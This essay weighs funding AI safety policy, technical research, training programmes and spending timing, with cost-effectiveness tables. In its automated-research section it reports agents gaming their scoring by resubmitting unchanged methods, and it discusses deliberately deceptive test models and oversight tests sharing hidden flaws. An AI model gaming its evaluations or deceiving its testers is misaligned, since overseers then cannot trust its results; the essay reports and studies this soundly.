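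This makes Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan better targets than you would expect from the number of AI companies there. Britain has a testing institute, and Google DeepMind is still legally based there. Canada has less to bargain with, so the case for working there depends more on low costs, as in ControlAI's one-person campaign, and on Canada's voice in treaty talks. If AI arrives before 2029, these countries probably won't have time to do much beyond testing models and preparing for misuse. They matter most from about 2030 to 2040, when there could be time for an agreement that depends on their factories.

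## What technical safety research adds

Technical research can lower risk without help from a legislature, because engineers at an AI company can adopt a better safety technique soon after they read about it. That makes it attractive to a funder who has found that $10 million of government engagement may achieve little. But a technique that no company uses doesn't lower risk, so for each research grant she needs to ask who would use the result and what using it would require of them.

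### How research lowers risk

Some technical research produces new methods, such as a filter that blocks jailbreaks, the prompts people use to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. A company that wants to stop jailbreaks will install a good filter whether or not a law requires one. But if a method makes the model much worse or delays its release by six months, a company that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals. Companies usually adopt such a method only if a government requires it of all of them or if they are willing to accept the disadvantage.

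Other research makes a known safety method cheaper. A company that refuses to use 20% more computing power for safety might agree to use 1% more. This research depends least on governments because it aims to lower the cost to what companies will pay voluntarily.

Research can also produce evidence that changes decisions. For example, researchers train models to deceive and then check whether existing tests catch them. If the tests fail, a company's safety staff can use the result to argue for delaying a release, with no government involved. The same result might persuade a senator, but then it lowers risk only if a law follows and someone enforces it. Research on how countries could inspect each other's data centres is useless unless governments sign an agreement.

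The most useful research depends on the level of political will. Under Plan D, which is close to today's world, Greenblatt expects a company's small safety team to concentrate on getting AI systems to do safety research and preparing to hand the work over to them. The team needs methods that a few people can apply quickly. Under Plan E, almost nobody at the company would use a new method, and he thinks the effort should go into increasing political will.

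### The case for research

Holden Karnofsky ran Coefficient Giving under its earlier name and now works at Anthropic. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says a company that chooses its safety measures well can get very large safety benefits while losing little competitiveness, and that other companies can then copy those measures. His wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a big financial stake in the company, so he has an interest in believing that a company can race and still be safe.

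Karnofsky's argument starts from a pessimistic view of the other companies. He thinks many of them want to race, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they accept them, whereas many people think AI developers would all like to slow down but can't because of their rivals. He expects progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries left the industry. Developers who want to race won't make sacrifices for safety, but they may adopt a measure that takes almost no money or effort and prevents embarrassing failures.

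Research also avoids a contest with AI companies, which can outspend the funder at every election. Nobody pays for a campaign to stop a company from adopting a cheap safety technique. A published technique is harder to undo than a law, since a later Congress can't repeal it. Even some people who want much more lobbying accept that companies will adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invents them.

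Technical researchers also find out sooner than lobbyists whether their work has succeeded. Karnofsky lists 39 projects he would like to see, and says most safety work now has measurable results, whereas people in the field once spent much of their time theorising or trying to convince others that the problem was real. Unlike a group that lobbies for a law, a team trying to detect deceptive models can count how many it catches. But success on models that researchers trained to deceive doesn't guarantee success on a model that learned to deceive by itself.

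Karnofsky sees no way to reach a truly low level of risk unless government policy plays an important role, because the science is immature and every company would have to follow the same rules. Companies' record on their more demanding safety promises supports him. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that even the companies with the best safety practices are retreating from earlier commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. A pause burdens a company more than almost any other safety measure, so the retreat fits the view that companies adopt only measures that demand little of them.

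### Practices that companies leave unused

If companies ignore good methods they already have, another method may not help much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies for SaferAI on 65 criteria, most of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18% and the best, Anthropic, 34%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 51%. (The figures that CeSIA's head quotes, 35% and 59%, probably come from another edition of the ratings.)

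The four parts of the score give a rough idea of where research is needed. The last column shows how much of the gap between the median score and 100% a company could close by copying its rivals.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best rival on each criterion | Share of the shortfall that copying would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% | 69% |
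| Treatment, such as security and safeguards | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% | 13% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% | 40% |

In governance, companies mostly need a reason to adopt practices that others already use, such as internal audits, on which seven of the 12 scored zero. A law or pressure from investors would help more here than a research grant. In risk analysis, even the best policies are poor, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary practices may still be under development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes so fast.

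Companies could raise some of their low scores in the third column without new research. For example, all 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, which a board could decide. But for measures against loss of control, most companies describe research they hope to do and have few safeguards to commit to, so regulators have little to enforce yet.

The scores cover written policies. A company may do more or less than it promises, and the study couldn't show whether a written process works in practice. It also scored Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026. The scores are good evidence that companies neglect known practices, but closing 40% of the gap in the scores might remove much more or much less than 40% of the risk.

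Michael Dickens doubts research for a different reason. When he compared policy and technical research in 2024 to decide where to donate, he was about 80% confident that policy was more promising. Experts disagreed about whether ordinary improvements to today's methods would be enough. He leaned towards thinking that alignment needed fundamentally new ideas, and he expected AI to arrive before researchers had them. Politics had also gone better than he expected, with wide support for SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it.

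He also thought he could judge policy groups better than research, because he has no expertise in AI and had seen respectable policy groups get poor results by worrying too much about their reputations. This is a sensible reason for one donor to prefer policy, but it doesn't apply to a funder with technical advisers. A year later he still favoured campaigning for a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, which he called a bad plan that was less bad than the others. He intended to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress. By then he also argued that a pause would give people time to deal with problems that alignment research doesn't address, such as misuse of AI and its effects on animals.

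His pessimism is about the research field as a whole, so it is weak evidence about any particular grant. A funder who shares it could still pay for research that helps a government decide when to stop or makes a pause easier to enforce.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

A September 2026 argument about company budgets gives donors a more practical way to choose between research grants. A company spends money on safety to protect its reputation and prevent lawsuits and new laws. It keeps spending until the next dollar would earn more making its models more capable. If a donor pays for the same safety work, the company can stop spending sooner.

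Suppose a company would spend $50 million on jailbreak filters. A donor gives $10 million to an outside laboratory, which publishes filters as good as those the company would have built with $10 million. The company now spends $40 million. Its models are as hard to jailbreak as they would have been without the grant, but it has another $10 million to spend on capabilities.

On this argument, donors add most where companies have no commercial motive, such as ambitious alignment research that may be useful only for much more powerful AI, methods for verifying a treaty, and advocacy. Companies already have a commercial reason to build filters, which protect their sales, and the attack on Hugging Face has given them a stronger reason to pay for security. A project that seemed like a valuable public contribution in 2024 may now resemble something a company would release within a few months anyway.

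The argument that companies will fund useful safety research themselves is right about some research but not all of it. A company may keep its filters secret, whereas a laboratory that depends on donations can publish its own for every developer to use. Companies also have too little reason to pay for research that mostly helps their rivals, so even commercially useful work can be underfunded. And companies often start late. A grant does a lot of good if it produces a method two years before a company would have and a dangerous model appears in between.

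Research that lowers costs also works differently from the filters in the example. If a method becomes ten times cheaper, a company may use more of it and end up safer, even if it was already paying for some of the work. The funder should therefore estimate how much of the benefit would have come anyway. If companies would have produced 80% of it, the grant's total benefit has to be five times as large to add as much as a grant for work they would never have done.

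### Preventing small incidents

The second, more disputed part of the same argument is that safety research may replace safety work that AI failures would have prompted anyway. Visible failures worry companies, voters and officials, who then put more effort into safety. That effort prevents failures, so the worry fades and the effort drops again. If research prevents a small incident, it may also prevent the alarm that would have led to a law.

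Supporters apply this argument only to the period before AI systems can take over, because a later failure might leave nobody able to respond. They conclude that donors should avoid work that mainly makes today's products look safe, and should fund advocates who can turn the next incident into policy. In an older version of the argument, researchers at AI companies may improve a company's image more than its safety, which weakens the case for restricting it.

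The July attack led to no new federal safety law within five months, which is evidence against relying on incidents to prompt legislation. An incident may also lead to a bad law or speed up the race with China. Nobody can be sure beforehand that a small incident will stay small, and the people it harms haven't agreed to serve as a warning. Researchers also learn from fixing minor failures, which is often the only practice they get before a serious one. An advocate who seemed to welcome accidents would soon lose officials' trust.

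A rough calculation suggests that research which prevents an incident does make Plan A less likely, but that this effect is small for most grants. Suppose an incident as large as the July attack raises the chance of Plan A by half a percentage point. Plan A lowers takeover risk by about 9.25 percentage points, after correcting for broken agreements and for what would have happened anyway, so the incident would lower it by 0.046 points. If a $10 million research grant has a one in 50 chance of preventing such an incident, the expected loss is 0.0009 points. That is an eighth of the 0.0074-point reduction in the corrected estimate for spending the same money on engagement. The grant would need a 16% chance of preventing the incident for the loss to reach 0.0074 points.

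Safety work can do harm in many other ways. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) quotes Karnofsky's view that the odds of doing good overall tend to be worse than 51 to 49, because people overestimate how reliably their actions help. Karnofsky still considers AI safety a high-impact cause. His doubt applies to advocates as much as to researchers, so it is a reason to allow for harm in both estimates rather than to prefer one option.

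### What automated research changes

AI systems can already do some safety research better and more cheaply than people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering agreement with users and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, tried each method for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results with each other.

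Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. The agents combined three to five tests so that a method scored zero unless it improved the model on every test, and the experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

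Twenty-eight people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years had up to eight hours each, and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 a researcher would receive for eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

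Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing results, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, whose score may have been partly luck. The experimenters also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. None of the cheating affected the reported results, but these agents made little effort to avoid detection.

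A smaller test came closer to how a company would use automated research. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and brought its score on a behavioural audit to 65% in about 60 hours. The released model, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten behaviours. Nobody checked whether the improvements in either test would last through extended training on other tasks.

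These results lower the value of paying people to do research that a benchmark can score. If AI could repeat a project for a few thousand dollars from 2029, funding it today matters only for the good it does before then. The project keeps 15% to 44% of the value it would have had without automation, depending on the leverage multipliers. Routine work on the ten behaviours in the experiment keeps less, since agents can do it now.

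AI agents that do safety research raise the value of research that would let people trust what the agents produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that the plan could fail even if none of the AI systems is trying to sabotage it. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect tests, and people may be consistently wrong about what those tests mean.

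Combining the tests is also difficult. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it in one case in 1,000, but if they share a flaw, all three may miss it in one case in ten. If copies of one AI model design all the tests, the tests could easily share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues add that training AI to please human reviewers tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but in AI safety the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous system.

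Some of this work needs years because each step depends on the last. Researchers have to find a method for training AI on questions whose answers people can't reliably check, test it on one generation of models, then see whether it still works on the next. Failures that appear only when an agent works for several days take many long experiments to study. Chen and colleagues expect this to make alignment research progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Equipment for verifying a treaty also has to be designed, built and tested against attempts to defeat it. More AI researchers can shorten some of these steps, but not a field trial that has to run for two years.

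A funder who expects full automation in 2027 has little time for slow research projects and should prefer methods that a company's safety team could use next year. If she gives substantial weight to the 2030s, she should start the slow projects now, because cheap AI labour later won't make up for the lost years. Even if she expects automation in 2027, she could pay people to build tests for behaviours that nobody can measure yet, since without those tests automated researchers would have no score to improve.

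### What a research grant has to achieve

On Greenblatt's original figures, $10 million of advocacy cuts takeover risk by 0.038 percentage points. The risk under Plan D is 45%, so a research grant of the same size would have to remove about 0.084% of that risk (0.038 ÷ 45) to do as much good. Later estimates of advocacy's effect are lower, so research would have to remove less.

| What $10 million of engagement achieves | Cut in takeover risk | Share of a 45% risk that research must remove |
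|---|---|---|
| Treaty, original figures | 0.038 points | 0.084% |
| Treaty, revised figures | 0.026 points | 0.058% |
| Treaty, revised figures with all corrections | 0.0074 points | 0.016% |
| Strong disclosure law | 0.01 points | 0.022% |

The corrected treaty estimate also allows for the world becoming safer without the grant, which lowers the average risk to 37.5%. Research has to remove 0.020% of that risk, so a target of 0.02%, or one part in 5,000, is close enough for the last two rows. The target is as uncertain as the engagement estimate it comes from, so it could be ten times higher or lower.

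Nobody has measured what share of takeover risk a research grant removes, but a rough model by Dickens helps with a guess. In the model, a grant solves alignment only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what the solution costs, just as a vote changes an election's result only if the election would otherwise be tied. His median guesses were that the solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Because both guesses are very uncertain, a grant is more likely to make the difference than the hundredfold gap suggests.

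His model made policy about three times as cost-effective as research. More pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, but research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government help was close to 50%. He calls the numbers made up and admits that he chose policy before he built the model.

The table below uses his $100 billion median and shows how much of the risk an extra $10 million of research would remove. It assumes that a solution removes all the risk and that the uncertainty about its cost follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The second column of results uses higher total spending because funding has grown so much since he built the model.

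| 80% interval for the cost of solving alignment | Total spending of $1 billion | Total spending of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 0.054% | 0.020% |
| $10 billion to $1 trillion | 0.008% | 0.012% |

With the wide interval, research beats the target if total spending is $1 billion and only matches it at $5 billion. With the narrow interval, it falls short in both cases. In the bottom row, extra spending makes the next grant more valuable because it brings the total closer to what a solution probably costs, so an option doesn't always become less valuable as its funding grows.

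The model treats alignment as a single problem that researchers either solve or don't. But Karnofsky's cheap measures could each remove a little risk without solving alignment, and some researchers expect a large amount of ordinary work on capable models to remove most of the risk. A simpler calculation still gives a similar answer. If $5 billion of research removed a tenth of the risk, the average $10 million would remove 0.02% of it.

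For a fair comparison with engagement, the research figure needs corrections too. The 0.020% in the table falls to 0.016% if the grant has a one in ten chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, as in the estimate for advocacy. If companies would have produced 10% of the benefit anyway, the grant removes 0.014% of the risk, which is somewhat below the target but well within the uncertainty. If they would have produced 80%, it removes only 0.003%, about a sixth of the target.

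These numbers are too rough to show whether research or engagement is better overall. But the two research grants differ by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that the funder can gain more by choosing carefully between research projects than by trying to settle that question. She should turn down a laboratory whose results a company would probably produce within a few months. She should consider a team that designs tests for deception that nobody can yet measure, or works out how to verify a treaty, as seriously as a good advocacy group.

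## What training new people adds

A team that designs tests for deception has to find researchers, and an advocacy group has to find people who can talk to legislators. The funder could instead pay for field-building, which would give both more people to choose from. She would get nothing for a while, but if the training succeeded, she would then get more work each year than she could have bought directly.

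Asya Bergal makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Her paper *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) gives the usual argument for training new people. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety almost doubles their own lifetime impact, and doing so may take very little time. The argument assumes that the friend would not have joined anyway and will be useful before the important decisions are made.

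### Early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked which kinds of work people should do early and which late. His reason for waiting is that people know less about a danger the further away it is. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

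Other work is better done early. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it should find out soon. A degree or a better-run organisation is useful for longer the earlier it comes. Recruits bring in more recruits, and Ord thought that one early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, though he was least certain how much this mattered.

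He concluded that people should build the movement, set its direction and gather flexible resources such as money and influence before doing most of the research on specific risks. He found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that attracts academics to the field or shows whether a risk is credible.

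When Ord advised concentrating on growth for "the next decade", which ended in 2024, he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Expert surveys then gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. A movement that grows 25% a year, the top of MacAskill and Taylor's range for effective altruism, would be about 265 times as large after 25 years if it never ran out of people to recruit, but less than twice as large after three years. Ord's current median of 2038 leaves time for some growth, but for anyone who expects automated AI research in 2027, his reasoning now favours direct work by people who are already trained.

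### How much a delay costs

Recruits who need two years of training have to make up for the same delay as any grant that does nothing until 2029. To contribute as much as people who start in January 2027, they have to do about 1.8 times as much work a year under the standard leverage multipliers, or about 1.2 times as much if the multipliers are equal.

The table adds delays of one and five years. It spreads each period's weight evenly over the years in that period and puts all the pre-2029 weight in 2027 and 2028.

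| Delay from January 2027 | Example | Break-even, standard multipliers | Break-even, equal multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A short fellowship and a job search | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | A master's degree | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | A doctorate | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The actual delay before new people contribute varies a lot. BlueDot Impact teaches courses of 25 to 40 hours, which people can finish in a week. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, lasts 12 weeks. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after they first got involved. But according to MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, the fellowship's most valuable results, such as new research organisations, usually come 6 to 18 months after the programme ends.

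Marius Hobbhahn's career shows that the time it takes to train a safety researcher depends heavily on when you start counting. Someone gave him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he began safety research in 2022. He joined MATS in early 2023, then founded Apollo Research to test models for deception. A funder who wants results before 2029 should pay for the last of these steps, which means finding people who already have most of the skills.

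The engineer with savings is one of them. She would lose about 5% of the total weight under the standard multipliers by doing a 12-week fellowship in early 2027, so the fellowship is worthwhile if it makes her a little over 5% more effective afterwards, a far smaller gain than the two-year degree required.

### What the first cost models assumed

Cost-effectiveness estimates for training date back to 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, commissioned a set of models. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist deliberately misleading inputs. Work on a topic ten times as relevant counts ten times as much. A professor counts as ten scientists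 and a doctoral student as a tenth of one.

| What the money pays for | Cost | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary-school students | $9 million | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |
| Five years of research by a very able doctoral student | $250,000 | 35 |
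| One year of research by a very able scientist | $500,000 | 170 |

By these estimates, stipends did twice as much good per dollar as paying a scientist directly, and the student group did almost as much. The Atlas Fellowship did far worse because each place cost so much and its participants were so young.

Most of the inputs were quick guesses, and a few of them greatly affect the results. The estimate for stipends fell from 18,000 to 340 once the modellers allowed for people leaving the field, lower productivity early in a career, and research losing 20% of its value with each year of delay. The Center for AI Safety also modelled events for working researchers. Its estimate for a $5,200 conference social was 29,000 research years per $1 million, about 170 times the figure for the scientist. That result depends on a guess that the attendees, many of them professors, would shift their research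 very slightly towards safety for years afterwards.

The 20% discount is still a useful check on the break-even table. It gives hurdles of about 1.3, 1.6 and 3.1 for delays of one, two and five years, close to those under the standard multipliers. However, the modellers chose it mainly because early researchers have more influence over a young field. The models are a poor guide to whether the funder should train researchers or advocates, because they include only technical research and would give no value to a student who became a Senate adviser.

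### What the programmes report now

MATS has trained 446 fellows and reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organisations. LASR Labs, another research fellowship, says 90% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". The programmes reported all these figures themselves.

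In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot did not define what it meant by an impactful role or explain its method, and LASR's 90% figure appeared only in recruitment posts. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. After the audit was published, the training programme ML4Good released its own impact assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group.

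MATS also surveyed its alumni in late 2025 and received 123 replies. In its results table, at least 83% of respondents from every cohort were at AI safety organisations, but its written summary gives "50–80%+", so it is unclear what MATS counts as an AI safety organisation. Successful alumni are more likely to answer, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. 32 alumni said better research skills had helped them, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps someone get a job, but the field gains little if the next candidate would have done the job as well.

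Thomas-Walters makes the same point about placement rates in general. A programme adds someone to the field only if they would not have entered it otherwise and their job would not have gone to someone equally good. In MATS's earlier survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen may well have found another way into the field.

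A better test would be fairly cheap. Most programmes score their applicants and reject the large majority, so they could compare the people just above the cutoff with those just below it. Eighteen months after the decision, a researcher would use mostly public profiles to look up who in each group was working full-time on AI safety. The two groups should be similar, because selectors are bad at fine distinctions. One senior researcher reviewed his early impressions of 60 junior researchers and found that he had rated the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average". Single cohorts are too small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

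One organiser at ML4Good objects that studying applicants near the cutoff would miss most of the benefit, since he expects the best three participants in a group of 15 to do more good than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replies that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either way, a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs to know about the people near the cutoff. Kidd argues that assigning places at random would waste the time of mentors, who are volunteers and want the strongest fellows. That is a reasonable objection to a randomised trial, but a study of past applicants wouldn't change who gets in.

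In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people further along in their careers. Of these, 60% named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Bergal warns that her team found some of the respondents through those same programmes and that respondents knew who was running the survey. The survey also covers only people who joined the field or seemed likely to, so it can't show how many took a course and did nothing more. It is decent evidence that programmes change some careers, but it doesn't give a cost per career changed.

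### What a training grant has to achieve

Suppose 80% of a programme's fellows go into AI safety, 30% of those would not have done so without the programme, and 40% of the jobs they take would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone clearly worse. Then about 10% of fellows (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4) are real additions to the field. The 30% and 40% are guesses, which is why the missing comparison groups matter.

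If recruits take two years to become useful, matching ten people who start in January 2027 takes 18 additional recruits, which means training roughly 190 fellows. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, so stipends and computing would come to $5.1 million, before housing, travel and staff. Employing the 18 recruits at $200,000 each would then cost $3.6 million a year, compared with $2 million for the ten people who could have started at once.

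If equally good people are already looking for work, the funder should hire them rather than train new ones. Training makes sense when the funder can't find suitable people at a reasonable salary. That may happen more often if funding keeps growing faster than the supply of experienced staff.

Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field sooner. A count of additions leaves out this speedup. Under the standard multipliers, someone who starts six months earlier in 2027 or 2028 adds about 11% of what a steady worker does over all the periods. In MATS's earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. If ten fellows in every hundred started useful work six months sooner, together they would add about as much as one steady worker, which is less than the ten additions in the example.

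### Which people are scarce

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. That is three or four for every technical researcher in McAleese's 2025 count. These newcomers need experienced supervisors, who are hard to find. Employers therefore look for people who can work independently from the start, and AI is also reducing the need for junior staff. Another fellowship for beginners would mostly add to the number of people competing for the same mentors and jobs.

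Żurek finds clearer shortages of research managers, senior operations staff and grantmakers. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers work in AI safety worldwide. A good research manager need not be an outstanding researcher, so some people who struggle to get research jobs could do more good by managing others. Żurek had been in the field for four months when she wrote the review, and much of her evidence comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving. One reader thought the field had overlooked the thousands of experienced organisers in environmental and labour movements.

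In policy, she counted 15 to 20 fellowships and guesses that several hundred people complete them each year. The fellowships can lead to influential jobs. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind among the places its alumni went that year. But Żurek cites unpublished data showing a need for experienced political operators, and some advocates complain that no comparable route leads into lobbying. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS made a related recommendation to place trainees directly in policy work.

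For advocacy, then, teaching experienced lobbyists about AI is probably better than teaching AI safety graduates to lobby. A lobbyist who already knows the committee staff might be useful within a year, which means a hurdle of 1.3, compared with 2.6 for a graduate who needs five years to build the same relationships. However, experienced lobbyists cost more and may care less about the cause, which partly offsets the time saved.

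### How training can fail or do harm

Some recruits end up making AI more powerful. MATS's 2024 alumni analysis listed three people who said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic, involved in pretraining, the main stage of building a model. Three could be an undercount if people who have left safety work are less likely to answer a safety programme's survey. If one in ten of a programme's added recruits did as much harm as each of the others did good, the net benefit would fall by a fifth and the two-year hurdle would rise from 1.8 to 2.2. The harm is smaller if those people would have joined an AI company anyway.

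Fast growth might also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, as Ord warned in 2014. Bergal accepts that field-building can misrepresent ideas to the public or give power to people who do harm, and she mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency founder who was once a major donor. Her best guess is still that past efforts did much more good than harm.

AI may be the bigger problem for new researchers. One commenter on Bergal's essay predicted that perhaps half the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as the AI systems of the time. If recruits become useful in 2029 and AI replaces both them and the experienced staff at the end of 2032, the hurdle under the standard multipliers rises from 1.8 to 2.8. If AI replaces only the recruits and the experienced staff stay useful in every period, it rises to 4.1, because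 the recruits' useful years carry only 24% of the weight. Other commenters replied that much of people's impact comes from policy and communication, where the prediction is less convincing. For some time after AI systems can write briefings, officials will probably still want to deal with a person they trust.

### Moving between policy and research

Trained people can change jobs as timelines become clearer, whereas the funder can't turn a finished research project into a lobbying campaign. Ord counted flexible resources among the best things to build early for this reason. Suppose the funder thinks policy and research are equally likely to matter more by 2029, and that a specialist in the wrong one does half as much good as a specialist in the right one. If the right specialist counts as 1, specialists average 0.75. Someone who can do either job equally well counts as 1 in both cases, which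 makes her a third more valuable. Under the standard multipliers, that gain outweighs a one-year delay but not a two-year one.

Few people are that flexible. A researcher who wants to work for the US government may need citizenship, a security clearance, a law or policy degree and a home in Washington, and a congressional adviser can't pick up machine learning in a month. Żurek reports high demand for people who combine technical and policy skills, so training them would address a shortage and keep the funder's options open. The funder could, for example, pay experienced engineers to spend a year in a legislator's office or a government testing institute. They would start with a skill those offices lack, and could return to research if AI arrived later than expected.

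## Whether to give now, invest or keep a reserve

Money is more flexible than people, because the funder can hold her $10 million until she knows which option needs it most. While she waits, the money earns interest and she learns more about which groups do good work. But if advanced AI arrives before she spends it, the money may do almost nothing for AI safety.

The planning weights give a rough estimate of how much she loses by waiting. If she invests the money at 7% a year and spends it in January 2029 instead of January 2027, it grows by a factor of 1.14. Under the standard leverage multipliers, a grant that does lasting good would have to do about 1.8 times as much good to make up for starting two years late. Allowing for the interest, she would need to find a project about 1.55 times as good as today's best one to break even. With equal multipliers, the grant would have to do only 1.2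 times as much good, and the interest almost covers the difference.

Delaying a grant loses more value when the grant does good only while it pays people's salaries, as with much lobbying. Under the standard multipliers, a year of such work in 2027 or 2028 counts 3.6 times as much as a year between 2029 and 2032.

### Why an unknown deadline favours early work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for more work on scenarios where AI arrives early, which almost everyone then thought unlikely. He started from the fact that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. If solving it might take anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion, each tenfold increase in total effort adds roughly the same chance of success. An extra dollar therefore helps less when more will have been spent by the time AI arrives. An early arrival leaves less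 time for spending, so each dollar aimed at that scenario adds more to the chance of success.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using estimates from colleagues. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the late case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra dollar aimed at early AI would do about three times as much good as one aimed at late AI.

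Cotton-Barratt's other model favors work on late AI. It assumes that work attracts more work, so anyone who makes the field 1% larger today makes it 1% larger permanently. The length of time left then doesn't matter, and early AI has an advantage only because people have done less work on it so far. His colleagues thought the late case had received three times as much work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

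The colleagues disagreed so much that combining their most extreme answers in the first model gives results anywhere from 0.12 to 153. The reasoning is more useful than the figure of 3.3, and newer forecasts strengthen it. If AI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2029, early arrival is 0.43 times as likely as later arrival. With the same 1.5 for relevance, the first model favours the early case if the late case ends up with more than about 1.6 times as much work. That seems very likely, because a lot of new money should reach the field after 2027.

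### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how much of its capital the whole field should spend each year. It models a single funder who controls all AI safety money and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Influence means any control over how developers build AI, from personal contacts to laws. Unspent money earns interest.

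The model follows three stocks. In the table, x is a year's spending on research and y is a year's spending on influence.

| Stock | Change in a year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Money, M | rM − x − y | Savings grow at rate r, which starts at 20% and falls to 8.5% |
| Research, R | x⁰·³ − 0.03R | Doubling the spending produces 23% more research, and old research loses 3% of its value a year |
| Influence, I | c × y⁰·² × I⁰·³ − 0.25I | Doubling the spending produces 15% more influence, and existing influence fades by a quarter a year |

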